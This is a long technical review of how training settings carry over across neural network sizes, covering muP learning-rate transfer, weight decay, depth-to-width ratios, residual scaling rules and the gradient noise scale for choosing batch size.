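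Noci, Meterez and colleagues (2024), in *Super Consistency of Neural Network Landscapes and Learning Rate Transfer*, trained a two-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with both muP and the NTK parametrization. Under muP, the sharpness (rescaled to suit the parametrization) followed nearly the same path at every width and settled close to the threshold of 2/η, and the best learning rate stayed the same. Under the NTK parametrization, wider networks had lower sharpness and the best learning rate shifted. Noci and colleagues reproduced some of these results with larger image networks and the language model GPT-2.

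Noci and colleagues suggest that learning rates transfer because the curvature along the training path does not depend on network size. This is plausible, since curvature limits how large a step can be. But once a network reaches the edge of stability, its sharpness stays near 2/η almost regardless of its size, so equal sharpness late in a run is weak evidence. The rise to that threshold is stronger evidence, because sharpness need not rise equally fast at different widths. They also found consistent sharpness across depths in networks that stayed below the threshold, and learning rates still transferred, so transfer does not require reaching the edge of stability. Still, the evidence is a correlation across parametrizations.

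Learning-rate transfer has been proved only in simpler cases, and the general case remains open. Kalra and Barkeshli describe Soufiane Hayou's proof for linear networks whose input and output layers stay at their initial values. For the first training step, the proof shows how quickly the best learning rate converges as width grows. For any fixed later step, it proves transfer but not the speed of convergence, and it also assumes that a single learning rate gives the lowest loss.

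The speed matters because a developer tunes at a finite width, where the best learning rate has not fully settled. Suppose its remaining error shrinks as n^(−β). Near the optimum, the extra loss grows with the square of the error in the learning rate (measured on a logarithmic scale), so it shrinks as n^(−2β). Suppose also that the loss that could still be removed by widening the network shrinks as n^(−α). If 2β is at least α, the extra loss from the imperfect learning rate shrinks at least as fast as the remaining benefit of width. Ghosh, Wu and Bietti proposed this criterion for "fast transfer" in 2025.

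Kalra and Barkeshli add an exponent, γ, that describes how the penalty for a given error changes with width. They call transfer robust if α − 2β + γ is negative. This value was −2.6 for muP and −3.5 for their baseline. Adding muP's attention scaling to the baseline without the faster embedding raised it to +0.5, so adopting only some of muP's rules can be worse for transfer than adopting none.

### Longer runs

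The derivation of muP lets the width grow while the number of steps stays the same. In practice, developers usually train larger models for longer, and longer runs need lower learning rates. Apte uses a cube-root rule from earlier work for this:

best learning rate for T steps = best learning rate for T₀ steps × (T/T₀)^(−1/3)

Apte tested the rule at width 256 with runs of 5,000, 10,000 and 20,000 steps. After rescaling, the best learning rates all lay near 0.02. For the longest run in the study, 376,000 steps at width 1,024, the rule gives a peak learning rate of about 0.0048.

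That run is nearly 19 times as long as the longest one in the test, and Apte did not check the prediction by tuning it. Also, the test varied AdamW's learning rate, but the long runs used Muon for most of their weights.

The exponent is uncertain too. For Scion at a fixed batch size, Filatov and colleagues found that the best learning rate fell as the number of tokens to the power −0.56. Doubling the number of tokens then means cutting the learning rate by 32%, compared with 21% under the cube-root rule. For a run 75 times as long, the predicted learning rates differ by a factor of 2.7. The optimizers and schedules were different, so both exponents may be right for their own setting, but neither can be treated as a constant for all neural network training.

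Run length can considerably change the learning rate for a large model. At a fixed depth, increasing the width from 256 to 4,096 multiplies the number of hidden weights by 256. If tokens per parameter and batch size stay the same, the run also has about 256 times as many steps. The width rule lowers the learning rate from 0.004 to 0.00025, and the cube-root rule then lowers it to about 0.00004.

When Kalra and Barkeshli trained each model on 20 tokens per parameter, the best learning rate fell as width increased, even after the 1/n scaling. Transfer was mostly robust without weight decay but became much less robust as they increased weight decay. Keeping the cumulative weight decay constant reduced this drift, but the loss then depended on the learning rate differently at each width.

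### Deeper networks and new data

Hou, Graham and Yurtsever (2026), in *Weight Scale Rebalancing*, tested muP as a rival to their own method. They tuned a vision transformer of width 128 with 12 layers on CIFAR, and used muP to set the learning rates of four larger networks. They trained these on ImageNet, a much larger collection of images, and compared them with networks tuned directly on ImageNet:

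| Network | Accuracy with muP | Accuracy with direct tuning | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 79.22% | 79.82% | 0.60 |
| ViT-B | 79.84% | 80.12% | 0.28 |
| Swin-T | 79.39% | 80.41% | 1.02 |
| Swin-B | 79.90% | 82.49% | 2.59 |

Swin-B is much deeper than the tuned network, with 18 blocks in its third stage alone. Its accuracy stalled in the middle of training and recovered as the learning rate fell, which suggests the steps were too large for that stage. muP alone covers only scaling with width, and other rules cover scaling with depth.

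Depth is probably not the whole explanation. The dataset also changed, and muP's creators had warned that settings may not carry over to new data. Each ImageNet result comes from a single run. But the three shallower networks lost much less under the same change of data, which suggests that depth is part of the problem.

### How much of the work weight decay does

Kosson and colleagues question whether muP's derivation describes most of a training run at all. They start from an identity for the outputs of a layer:

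relative change of outputs = alignment ratio × relative change of weights

The alignment ratio compares how strongly an update acts on a layer's inputs with how strongly the existing weights do, for matrices of equal size. muP assumes this ratio is proportional to √n, because updates line up with the inputs and random weights do not. At width 256, the ratio would be 16 and the relative change in the weights from the first update would be 0.004/(1/16), or 0.064. At width 4,096, the ratio would be 64 and the relative change 0.016. The ratio multiplied by the relative change is 1.024 at both widths.

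In LLaMA-style language models, the alignment ratio initially differed between widths, as muP assumes, but it soon fell to about 1 at all of them. Kosson and colleagues show that this can happen if the batch is large relative to the width. An update computed from one example points along that example's input, whereas an update from many examples combines many inputs and aligns less well with each. Once the ratio is the same at all widths, equal changes in the outputs require equal relative changes in the weights, which contradicts muP's scaling.

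Weight decay can produce these equal changes. In AdamW, each step pushes the weights outwards by an amount that depends on η and shrinks them by the fraction ηλ, where λ is the weight-decay coefficient. If successive updates are roughly unrelated, a weight's mean square grows by η² per step and shrinks by 2ηλ times its current value. Growth and shrinkage balance when the typical weight is √(η/2λ). The relative change per step is then √(2ηλ), which depends only on the product of η and λ.

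There are two common choices when muP divides the learning rate by 16. One leaves λ alone. The other, called independent weight decay, multiplies λ by 16 so that ηλ stays the same. With λ at 0.1 in the narrow network, this estimate gives:

| | Width 256 | Width 4,096, same λ | Width 4,096, independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 0.004 | 0.00025 | 0.00025 |
| λ | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.6 |
| Relative weight change at the start | 0.064 | 0.016 | 0.016 |
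| Relative weight change at balance | 0.028 | 0.007 | 0.028 |

Leaving λ unchanged preserves muP's fourfold difference in relative change throughout training, while independent weight decay eventually removes it. Kosson and colleagues trained LLaMA-style models on 20 billion tokens and found, as several earlier studies had, that learning rates transferred well only with independent weight decay. If muP's assumptions held throughout training, leaving λ unchanged should have worked better.

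On this account, muP matters mainly early in training. It gives wide networks smaller relative changes until weight decay has brought their weights into balance, much like a longer warmup. Kosson and colleagues could largely replace muP's learning-rate scaling with stronger explicit warmup. They also explain why learning rates transfer to some extent without weight decay. In that case, the weights grow until their size is proportional to the learning rate, so the relative change no longer depends on the learning rate.

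Kalra and Barkeshli credit the embedding's learning rate instead, but the two findings are compatible. They scaled weight decay so that ηλ did not depend on width in either the baseline or muP, then looked for the most important remaining difference, whereas Kosson and colleagues asked whether the hidden layers need the 1/n rule after the early phase. The two groups do disagree about how essential weight decay is, since Kalra and Barkeshli found reliable transfer without it in their most stable variants, and adding it did not fix the least stable one.

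### The norm of the output layer

Filatov and colleagues propose a different quantity that should stay constant as run length changes, as well as width. It is a norm of the output layer, which turns a language model's last hidden values into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The norm is the largest score the layer could give any token if its inputs had a typical size of 1.

They trained a model with 69 million parameters on between 2 billion and 138 billion tokens, tuning the learning rate for each of several batch sizes. For every run length, the best combination of learning rate and batch size ended with an output norm near 2⁷, or 128. They then fixed the run length at 8.6 billion tokens and made the model either up to 12 times as wide (1.3 billion parameters) or up to 32 times as deep. The norm at the optimum again stayed close to 2⁷. They call this norm transfer. No run combined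 the largest model with the most tokens, so the evidence covers changes in model size and run length separately.

The right norm is necessary but not sufficient for the best loss. For a given run length, every batch size reached a norm of about 2⁷ at some learning rate, but only one pair of batch size and learning rate gave the lowest loss. A developer could use the norm to recognize a badly chosen learning rate, but would still need separate scaling rules to find the best pair.

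The value also depends on the training recipe. With Adam and its usual momentum, the best norm was about 2¹¹, 16 times as high. It was only about 2³ after the experimenters removed the normalization just before the output layer, probably because the layer's inputs could then grow, so smaller weights could produce equally large scores. In that case the norm is not dimensionless by itself, and the norm times the size of the inputs would be a better candidate. Like sharpness, the output norm results from training, and nobody can set it directly in advance.

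### The same setting, different models

Learning-rate transfer means that the learning rate with the lowest final loss stays the same as width changes. On a plot of final loss against learning rate for two widths, the lowest points can occur at the same learning rate even though one curve is far below the other. When Filatov and colleagues widened their model, the best norm likewise stayed almost the same while the loss fell. For two networks to be similar in the physical sense, their losses would also have to agree after suitable rescaling.

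Noci and colleagues measured how far narrower networks strayed from a network of width 4,096, which stood in for an infinitely wide one, under muP. The difference in sharpness shrank towards zero during training. The difference in loss grew roughly as the number of steps to a power above 0.6, so training ten times as long made it at least four times as large. The difference in the largest eigenvalue of the neural tangent kernel, which measures how strongly a step changes the network's outputs, grew with the square of the number of steps.

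When the scaled learning rate is held fixed, networks of different widths therefore have nearly the same best setting and start training similarly, but the wider ones then learn faster. This is enough for a developer who wants to avoid tuning a large model, but not for a researcher who wants to study a small model in place of a large one and needs the two to stay alike, because the gap in loss kept growing during training in these experiments.

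## Depth divided by width

muP carries settings from a narrow network to a wide one with the same number of layers, but developers usually make large networks deeper as well. Units alone cannot single out depth over width, L/n, because it is a ratio of two counts. The reason to consider it comes from a short calculation about random networks.

### Signals in random networks

Take a network of L layers with n units each and no nonlinearity. Each layer multiplies its input by an n-by-n matrix of independent Gaussian weights with mean 0 and variance 1/n. Let q be the mean square of the values in a layer, which measures the strength of the signal. For a given q, each value in the next layer is a Gaussian variable with variance q, so

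new q = old q × (average of the squares of n standard Gaussian variables)

That average has a mean of 1 and a variance of 2/n, so the mean of its square is 1 + 2/n. The layers are independent, so these factors multiply:

mean of q² / (mean of q)² = (1 + 2/n)^L ≈ exp(2L/n)

The fourth moment of the signal divided by the square of its second moment would be 1 if every random draw of the weights gave the same signal strength. It grows as the draws differ more.

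| Width | Layers | Depth over width | Moment ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 0.1 | 1.219 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 0.1 | 1.221 |
| 100 | 100 | 1 | 7.245 |

The first two networks differ tenfold in both width and depth but vary almost equally from draw to draw. In the third, the mean signal is as strong as in the others, but half of all draws leave less than about 37% of the initial strength, and a few very strong signals raise the mean.

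The moment ratio goes to 1 as the width goes to infinity at a fixed depth, and grows without limit as the depth goes to infinity at a fixed width. In *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory*, Roberts and Yaida (2021) let both go to infinity while keeping r = L/n constant. The moment of order 2m, divided by its value for a Gaussian variable, then approaches exp(m(m − 1)r), which gives the exp(2r) above when m = 2. In this limit, two networks with the same r have the same value of this quotient for every m.

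Roberts and Yaida find that in networks with nonlinear units, the main differences between a finite network and an infinitely wide one are all proportional to L/n. These include the departure of the signals from a Gaussian distribution, the statistical dependence between units in the same layer, and the variation from draw to draw. The result requires initial weights of exactly the right size. If the variance of the weights in the linear network were 10% too large, the mean signal would grow by a factor of about 14,000 over 100 layers.

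The result also covers only the leading corrections. Smaller corrections, such as terms proportional to L/n², do not depend on L/n alone, so the first two rows of the table differ slightly.

Roberts and Yaida expect networks to work best when L/n is small but not zero. In their setup, infinitely wide networks cannot learn features, and networks about as deep as they are wide have chaotic signals. The objection to infinite width does not apply under muP, where infinitely wide networks still learn features.

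### Adding the number of examples

In one special case, depth over width has to share its role with the size of the dataset. Hanin and Zlokapa (2022), in *Bayesian Interpolation with Deep Linear Networks*, studied linear networks with a single output. Instead of gradient descent they used Bayesian inference, which in effect draws random weights and keeps only the draws that fit the training data exactly. If the width is much larger than both the depth and the number of examples, the resulting predictions depend on a single group, which they call the effective depth:

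effective depth = layers × training examples / width

A product of L random matrices of width n shrinks its input almost to nothing in all but roughly n/L directions. The justification for the effective depth is that it compares the number of examples with the number of these remaining directions. For instance, a network of width 10,000 has an effective depth of 1 with either 10 layers and 1,000 examples or 20 layers and 500 examples.

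Doubling the width, the depth and the number of examples leaves depth over width unchanged but doubles the effective depth. So even for linear networks, matching depth over width does not make the predictions match if the larger network trains on more data, as large language models normally do.

In this setting, a larger effective depth also helps, because the predictions approach those that Hanin and Zlokapa show to be optimal. The chaotic signals in a random network might suggest the opposite. Nobody has shown that the same dimensionless group governs nonlinear networks trained by gradient descent.

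### Residual connections

Transformers differ from the networks above in that they have residual connections. Each block of layers adds its output to its input instead of replacing it:

new h = h + s × F(h)

Here h is the list of values that passes through the network, F is the block, and s is a multiplier. If F is a single random matrix of the kind above, the same calculation shows that each block multiplies the mean of q by 1 + s² and, for small s, adds a relative variance of about 4s²/n. Over L blocks, the variance comes to 4/n if s is 1/√L and to 4/(nL) if s is 1/L. In neither case does it depend on L/n. With 100 layers of width 100, the results are:

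| Network | Growth of the mean signal | Moment ratio |
|---|---|---|
| No residual connections | 1 | 7.2 |
| Residual, s = 1 | 10³⁰ | 4.4 |
| Residual, s = 1/√L | 2.7 | 1.04 |
| Residual, s = 1/L | 1.01 | 1.0004 |

Transformers also normalize the input to each block, which prevents the explosive growth in the second row. With either kind of scaling, depth over width no longer controls the variation between random networks at the start of training. Both multipliers keep the signal stable, so the choice between them depends on how the blocks learn.

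Dey, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Don't be lazy*, explain the difference with a network of width 1 in which each block multiplies its input by two weights:

new h = h + L^(−α) × w₂w₁h

For the total change in the output to stay about the same at any depth, each of the L blocks should contribute about 1/L. The weights therefore have to move by about L^(α−1) per step. A step changes both weights, which produces two kinds of terms:

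- one weight changes: L^(−α) × L^(α−1) = 1/L
- both weights change: L^(−α) × L^(2(α−1)) = L^(α−2)

The ratio of the second term to the first is L^(α−1). This ratio is constant when α is 1, but falls as 1/√L when α is 1/2, so going from 2 layers to 128 makes the second term eight times smaller relative to the first. As depth grows in that case, each block behaves more like a linear function of its own weights. A learning rate tuned on a shallow network, where the second term still matters, may therefore not suit a deep one. Dey and colleagues call the version with α = 1 CompleteP because every layer continues to learn fully nonlinearly.

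Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Condition for μP under Width-Depth Scaling*, reach the same rule by extending the spectral condition for width. For a block with two matrices, they require three products to be about 1/L: the multiplier times the norms of the first matrix and the second's update, the multiplier times the norms of the second matrix and the first's update, and the multiplier times the norms of both updates. Multiplying the first two products and dividing by the third gives the multiplier times the norms of the two initial matrices, so this must also be about 1/L. At muP's usual initial size, the multiplier is then 1/L.

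A block with only one matrix has no term that combines two updates, so its multiplier can be as large as 1/√L. This largely reconciles the two rules, since the attention and feed-forward blocks of a transformer contain several matrices. The derivation covers one training step of a linear network on one example, and Zheng and colleagues need further assumptions to extend it to ordinary training. In their experiments with GPT-2-style models, settings transferred reliably under the 1/L rule but often did not under the 1/√L rule.

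### Testing CompleteP

Greg Yang and colleagues had argued in 2023 that no choice of α would let settings transfer across depth, and that 1/2 worked best in practice. Dey and colleagues tested this on transformers with 2 to 128 layers, each trained on 300 million tokens. The best learning rate and the best initial weight size drifted with depth under muP alone and under the 1/√L rule. Under CompleteP, they stayed the same. (CompleteP also adjusts weight decay and a few smaller settings, and keeps AdamW's learning rate constant as depth grows.)

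In longer runs with 20 tokens per parameter, the learning rate mattered much less, but CompleteP still reached the lowest loss. The largest models in this comparison had about 1.5 billion parameters, not counting embeddings:

| Rule | Width | Layers | Loss | Average test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| muP alone | 1,984 | 32 | 2.302 | 54.3% |
| 1/√L | 1,984 | 32 | 2.326 | 54.3% |
| CompleteP | 1,984 | 32 | 2.286 | 55.2% |
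| muP alone | 832 | 179 | 2.386 | 52.0% |
| 1/√L | 832 | 179 | 2.417 | 50.1% |
| CompleteP | 832 | 179 | 2.330 | 54.3% |

Going from 32 layers to 179 raised the loss by 0.084 under muP alone but by only 0.044 under CompleteP. About half of the increase under muP therefore came from poor scaling rules rather than from the very deep, narrow shape itself. This is a reason to be cautious about any comparison of shapes that did not adjust the settings for depth.

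### Is there a best shape?

Experimenters usually quote the inverse ratio, width over depth. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues reported that varying this ratio by a factor of 40 changed the loss by only a few percent when the number of parameters outside the embeddings was held fixed. A model with 6 layers and a width of 4,288 had a loss within 3% of that of a model with 48 layers and a width of 1,600.

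However, a 3% difference in loss is substantial. In the scaling law from the same paper, the loss is proportional to the number of parameters raised to the power −0.076, so making up 3% takes nearly 50% more parameters. The paper's conclusion is right for rough predictions of the loss, but a developer paying for a large run may well care about the difference.

Levine, Wies and colleagues argued in *The Depth-to-Width Interplay in Self-Attention* (2020) that the best ratio of width to depth grows with model size. They measured how well a simplified transformer can represent dependencies between two groups of its inputs. This capacity grows extremely fast with depth at first, but beyond a threshold proportional to the logarithm of the width, an extra layer helps no more than extra width does. A deeper network therefore has to be exponentially wider to make good use of all its layers. The researchers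 trained networks with 6 to 48 layers, found transitions consistent with this threshold, and extrapolated to much larger models.

Dey and colleagues controlled the settings better and also found that the best ratio grows with model size. They trained 7 to 10 shapes at each of three sizes, and the best ratio roughly doubled from the smallest size to the largest. The same shapes were best under muP alone as under CompleteP, so better scaling rules reduced the disadvantage of deep models without changing which shapes were best.

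| Source | Parameters | Best width | Best depth | Width over depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dey and colleagues, tested | 50 million | 512 | 16 | 32 |
| Dey and colleagues, tested | 300 million | 1,024 | 24 | 43 |
| Dey and colleagues, tested | 1.5 billion | 1,984 | 32 | 62 |
| Levine and colleagues, projected | 125 million | 555 | 23 | 24 |
| Levine and colleagues, projected | 1.3 billion | 1,550 | 42 | 37 |
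| Levine and colleagues, projected | 175 billion | 13,500 | 80 | 169 |
| Levine and colleagues, projected | 1 trillion | 30,100 | 95 | 317 |

*The Depth Delusion* (Fahim and Karim, 2026) makes a stronger claim for width. It reports that the best width grows as compute to the power 0.34 and the best depth only as compute to the power 0.12, and that too many layers can make a model worse. In its largest comparison, a model with 32 layers of width 4,096 had a lower loss (2.298) than one with 64 layers of width 2,816 (2.417).

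This is weak evidence. Fahim and Karim used only one random seed, and they used the same peak learning rate for every shape, which is likely to put deep models at a disadvantage. They also give the size of the 64-layer model as both 7.08 billion and 6.38 billion parameters. The lower figure fits the model's shape and makes it 7% smaller than the model it was compared with. Their estimate that GPT-3, with 96 layers, is about four times too deep relies on a logarithmic formula. Their alternative power-law fit would allow about 60 layers if the two formulas agree at width 512.

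On the other side, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, argue that the best ratio is constant. They propose that width m and depth ℓ each add a separate term to the loss:

loss = a/m + b/ℓ + terms that do not depend on shape

A transformer of width m and depth ℓ has about 12m²ℓ parameters. For a fixed number of parameters, the loss is lowest when the width term, a/m, is twice the depth term, b/ℓ, so the best m/ℓ is a/(2b) at every size. Fitting the formula to DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla models gives a best m/ℓ of about 64.

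The constant ratio depends on the two terms having the same exponent. If the depth term fell faster than the width term, the best width would grow faster than the best depth. In the shapes that Dey and colleagues found best, width grew 3.9-fold while depth doubled, which would require the exponent for depth to be about twice the exponent for width. Liu and Gore's paper is a position paper, and they acknowledge that the small range of sizes in one of their datasets limits the evidence for the two exponents. *Theory of Scaling Laws for In-Context Regression* (2025) notes that existing theory cannot justify a fixed ratio as the best use of compute.

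Tests so far suggest that the best ratio of width to depth grows slowly with model size, at least up to 1.5 billion parameters. This trend is uncertain because the loss changes little near the best ratio. In Liu and Gore's fit, any ratio from about 20 to 180 adds less than 5% to the part of the loss that training can remove. All the best ratios in the table except the last fall within that range, so fixing the ratio within it raises the loss only slightly. The Celerity language models from the chip company Cerebras, for example, keep the ratio close to 50, with widths from 640 to 2,048 and depths from 13 to 40 layers. A fixed ratio also removes one difference between models whose loss curves are being compared.

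The best shape also depends on whether the developer wants to save arithmetic operations or GPU time. *Gemstones* (McLeish, Kirchenbauer and colleagues, 2025) trained 22 models of 50 million to 2 billion parameters, with 3 to 80 layers, on 350 billion tokens each. Deeper models reached a lower loss for a given number of operations, but wider models did so for a given number of GPU hours because the training software ran wide layers more efficiently. The least efficient shapes used about 50% more operations than necessary and over 200% more GPU time.

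In *Gemstones*, McLeish and colleagues divided the learning rate by the width times the square root of the depth. Dey and colleagues object that this rule handicaps deep models. If they are right, the advantage of depth for a given number of operations may be larger than *Gemstones* reports. The result for GPU time would change with different hardware or software, so no ratio of layers to units could capture it.

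### Equal loss and equal abilities

A transformer applies its layers one after another, so its depth limits how many successive operations it can perform before it predicts the next token. Two models with equal loss but different depths might therefore differ on tasks that take many steps.

Among the 1.5-billion-parameter models of Dey and colleagues, the 32-layer model with the 1/√L rule had a loss of 2.326 and the 179-layer model with CompleteP had a loss of 2.330. Both averaged 54.3% on the tests. This suggests that, at equal loss, shape matters little for common-sense questions, general knowledge and reading comprehension. But the two models also differed in their scaling rules, and an average can hide differences between tasks. For example, two of the 32-layer models had the same average, although one was 2.6 points better at predicting the last word of a passage and the other was 2.9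 points better at answering yes-or-no questions.

In *Gemstones*, deeper models scored higher on average than wider ones trained with about the same compute. Among models of about 1 billion parameters, accuracy rose from 8 layers to 18 to 36. The deeper models also had lower loss, which could explain most of their advantage, since a single curve relating loss to average error fitted all the shapes well. The points scattered more around the curve than in earlier work, which McLeish and colleagues attribute to the variety of widths and depths. Shape may therefore still have some effect on error when loss is equal.

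Yi Tay and colleagues found in 2022 that a model's shape had little effect on pretraining loss but a strong effect on performance after fine-tuning, which is further training on a particular task. Jackson Petty and colleagues studied compositional tasks, in which a model has to combine familiar parts in new ways, and found that adding layers brought diminishing benefits in transformers with fewer than 400 million parameters. If that pattern holds in larger models, the number of layers would matter most when there are few of them.

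Liu and Gore give a reason to expect only modest effects. They argue that the layers of current language models mostly make similar small corrections whose errors average out, rather than each building on the one before. This would explain why the loss falls only as 1/ℓ. But the loss is an average over all tokens, and most tokens may not need a long chain of steps, so a model could still depend on its depth for the few that do.

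Models with the same ratio of width to depth can still differ in how many successive operations they can perform per token. The smallest Celerity model has about the same ratio as the largest, but it has 13 layers and the largest has 40, so it can perform about a third as many. A researcher who uses a small model to study multi-step reasoning in a large one may need to match the number of layers, even if that makes the small model's shape less efficient.

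## Batch size divided by gradient noise scale

Two networks can match in shape and scaled learning rate but still differ in how noisy their updates are, which depends on the batch size. A small batch gives a rough estimate of the gradient, and a large one gives a better estimate but takes more computation. The gradient noise scale is the batch size at which noise and signal in the estimate are equally strong. The batch size divided by the noise scale is dimensionless and predicts roughly how much extra data training with a large batch requires.

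### Signal and noise in one step

McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, derive the noise scale from the effect of a single step on the loss. With only one parameter, let g be the true gradient (the average over all possible examples), h the curvature, and σ² the variance of the gradient from one example to the next. A batch of B examples estimates g with a variance of σ²/B. To second order, one step of SGD with learning rate η changes the loss on average by

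−ηg² + ½η²h × (g² + σ²/B)

The first term is the gain from moving downhill. The second is the cost of overshooting, which noise increases. Choosing η to make the sum as low as possible gives

best η = (1/h) / (1 + (σ²/g²)/B)

best improvement = (g²/2h) / (1 + (σ²/g²)/B)

Without noise, the best learning rate would be 1/h and the improvement would be g²/(2h). Noise reduces both by the same factor, which depends only on the batch size and the noise scale, σ²/g².

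For instance, if the average gradient is 1 and the gradients of single examples have a standard deviation of 30, the noise scale is 900 examples. A step with a batch of 100 then achieves 10% of the greatest possible improvement, a batch of 900 achieves 50%, and a batch of 8,100 achieves 90%. Increasing the batch from 100 to 900 therefore multiplies the improvement per step by 5, while increasing it from 900 to 8,100 multiplies it by only 1.8.

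With many parameters, g becomes a list of gradients G, h a matrix of curvatures H, and σ² a matrix Σ of variances and covariances. The same calculation gives the full noise scale, and a simpler version follows if the curvature is the same in every direction:

full noise scale = tr(HΣ) / (GᵀHG)

simple noise scale = tr(Σ) / |G|²

Here tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, so tr(Σ) is the sum of the gradient's variances over all the parameters. Nearly everyone uses the simple form because finding H takes a lot of computation. McCandlish and colleagues call the simple form's assumption of equal curvature in every direction unrealistic. The edge of stability is a good reason to agree, since the loss there curves far more in a few directions than in the rest.

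The noise scale is a number of examples or tokens, so only the ratio of batch size to noise scale is independent of the unit. A batch of 2,000 sequences with a noise scale of 1,000 sequences has a ratio of 2, whether both are counted in sequences or in tokens. Rescaling all the parameters by c also leaves the ratio unchanged, because it divides both the gradient variance and the squared gradient by c². Rescaling different parameters by different factors can change the ratio, as it can change the product of learning rate and sharpness.

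### Measuring it with two batch sizes

Nobody can observe the true gradient directly, but its size follows from how the measured gradient shrinks as the batch grows. On average,

|measured gradient|² = |G|² + tr(Σ)/B

Measuring the average squared gradient norm at two batch sizes gives two equations for the two unknowns, tr(Σ) and |G|². Suppose the average is 5 for batches of 32 examples and 1.5 for batches of 256. Then tr(Σ) is (5 − 1.5)/(1/32 − 1/256), or 128, and |G|² is 5 − 128/32, or 1. The simple noise scale, tr(Σ)/|G|², is 128 examples.

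This adds almost no computation to a large training run, where each processor computes a gradient from its own share of the batch before all of them average their results, because the software only has to record the size of the gradient before and after the averaging. Single measurements are very noisy, so McCandlish and colleagues average the estimates of tr(Σ) and |G|² separately over many steps before taking their ratio.

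### What a larger batch costs

The result for one step leads to a formula for a whole run if the noise scale stays constant. Suppose a run with enormous, noise-free batches would reach some target loss in S_min steps. A batch of size B makes less progress per step, so it needs

T = S_min × (1 + B_crit/B)

steps, where B_crit, the critical batch size, should equal the noise scale. Multiplying by B gives the number of tokens:

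D = D_min × (1 + B/B_crit)

D_min is S_min times B_crit, the number of tokens the run would need with very small batches. With a critical batch size of 1 million tokens and a D_min of 20 billion, the formulas give:

| Batch size (tokens) | B/B_crit | Tokens needed | Relative to minimum | Steps needed | Relative to minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250,000 | 0.25 | 25 billion | 1.25 | 100,000 | 5 |
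| 1 million | 1 | 40 billion | 2 | 40,000 | 2 |
| 4 million | 4 | 100 billion | 5 | 25,000 | 1.25 |

Going from the first batch size to the second uses 60% more tokens and reduces the number of steps by 60%. Going from the second to the third uses 150% more tokens and reduces the number of steps by under 40%. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much the developer values time, since processors can work through a batch in parallel but must take the steps one after another.

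The formula relates two dimensionless groups, B/B_crit and D/D_min, without any fitted exponent, which is the form engineers look for in a scale test. It also has complete similarity in Barenblatt's sense at small batches, because D/D_min approaches 1 and no longer depends on batch size. McCandlish and colleagues saw this in a small image network, where runs far below the critical batch size made similar progress per example and runs far above it made similar progress per step.

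### Predicting the critical batch size

To test the theory, McCandlish and colleagues trained networks at many batch sizes, tuned the learning rate separately for each, and recorded how many steps and examples each run needed to reach various targets. The trade-off formula fitted most of these curves very well. They then compared the critical batch size from the fits with the simple noise scale, averaged over a run. Some of their results are:

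| Task | Unit | Simple noise scale | Critical batch size | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying handwritten digits (MNIST) | images | 900 | 200 | 4.5 |
| Classifying house numbers (SVHN) | images | 4,000 | 500 | 8 |
| Classifying photographs (ImageNet) | images | 30,000 | 15,000 | 2 |
| Compressing and rebuilding house numbers | images | 2 | 40 | 0.05 |
| Predicting text (Billion Word) | tokens | 150,000 | 100,000 | 1.5 |
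| Playing the video game Dota, one against one | frames | 300,000 | 3,000,000 | 0.1 |

The critical batch size varies by a factor of 75,000 between these tasks, so a measurement that takes little compute and usually comes within a factor of ten is useful. It is much less useful for choosing between batches of 1 million and 4 million tokens. The trade-off formula is therefore better supported than the claim that the noise scale predicts the formula's critical batch size. Part of the error comes from ignoring curvature, since the full noise scale, which accounts for curvature, gave a better prediction for the house-number classifier trained with SGD.

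The noise scale also rises during training, often by a factor of ten or more, because the average gradient shrinks while the differences between examples remain. In the text task, it started at about 1,000 tokens. Recurrent networks (an older type of language model) of three sizes had about the same noise scale there at equal loss, and the larger ones ended with a higher noise scale only because they reached a lower loss.

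### Training temperature

The noise scale depends on the learning rate of the run in which one measures it. Near a minimum, noise keeps a parameter jittering around the lowest point. For the one-parameter quadratic with a small ηh, its mean squared distance from the minimum settles at ησ²/(2hB). The squared gradient is h² times this, so

noise scale = σ²/g² = 2B/(ηh)

A lower learning rate or a larger batch lets the parameters settle closer to the minimum, where the gradient is smaller and the noise scale is therefore larger. How close they settle depends on what McCandlish and colleagues call the temperature of training, which for SGD with small batches is the learning rate divided by the batch size. The name comes from an analogy with particles, which move further up the walls of a valley when they are hot.

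They tested this by cutting the temperature to one sixteenth of its value partway through a run, using a smaller learning rate, a larger batch or both. The noise scale rose about 16-fold each time and returned roughly to its old value when they restored the settings. The result held for an image classifier trained with SGD and a language model trained with Adam.

This result is a problem for the ratio of batch size to noise scale, because if a batch 16 times as large also makes the noise scale 16 times as large, the ratio doesn't change. In the quadratic example, the ratio is ηh/2, half the product of learning rate and curvature, for any batch size. Like that product, the ratio is then partly a value that training settles into.

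A learning rate that is too low inflates the noise scale and makes a needlessly large batch look efficient, so the remedy is to measure the noise scale at a well-tuned learning rate. Tuned runs with different batch sizes have about the same temperature, and McCandlish and colleagues found that their noise scales agreed at equal loss. Finding the critical batch size from complete, tuned runs also avoids the problem, but takes far more computation.

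### Linear and square-root rules

Keeping the temperature constant requires the learning rate to change with the batch size. For SGD, the formula for the best learning rate is linear at small batch sizes, so doubling the batch size doubles the best learning rate. The increase is smaller near the noise scale. If the noise scale is 1 million tokens, raising the batch size from 50,000 to 100,000 tokens multiplies the best learning rate by 1.9, but raising it from 1 million to 2 million multiplies it by only 1.3.

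Adam needs a different rule because it divides each gradient by its recent typical size. With a small batch, most of that size is noise, about σ/√B, so the average step is roughly ηg√B/σ. Quadrupling the batch therefore doubles the average step at a fixed learning rate. But each step then uses four times as many examples, so it has to be four times as long to make the same progress per example. Doubling the learning rate supplies the other factor of two, which is the square-root rule.

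McCandlish and colleagues found that the best learning rate for Adam and a similar optimizer scaled as the batch size raised to a power between 0.5 and 1, depending on the task. They suggest that Adam's average of squared gradients, which often covers about 1,000 steps, may react too slowly to changes in the noise for the square-root rule to hold exactly. With AdamW, one can instead keep the learning rate fixed and change the weight decay with the batch size.

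### Measurements on newer networks

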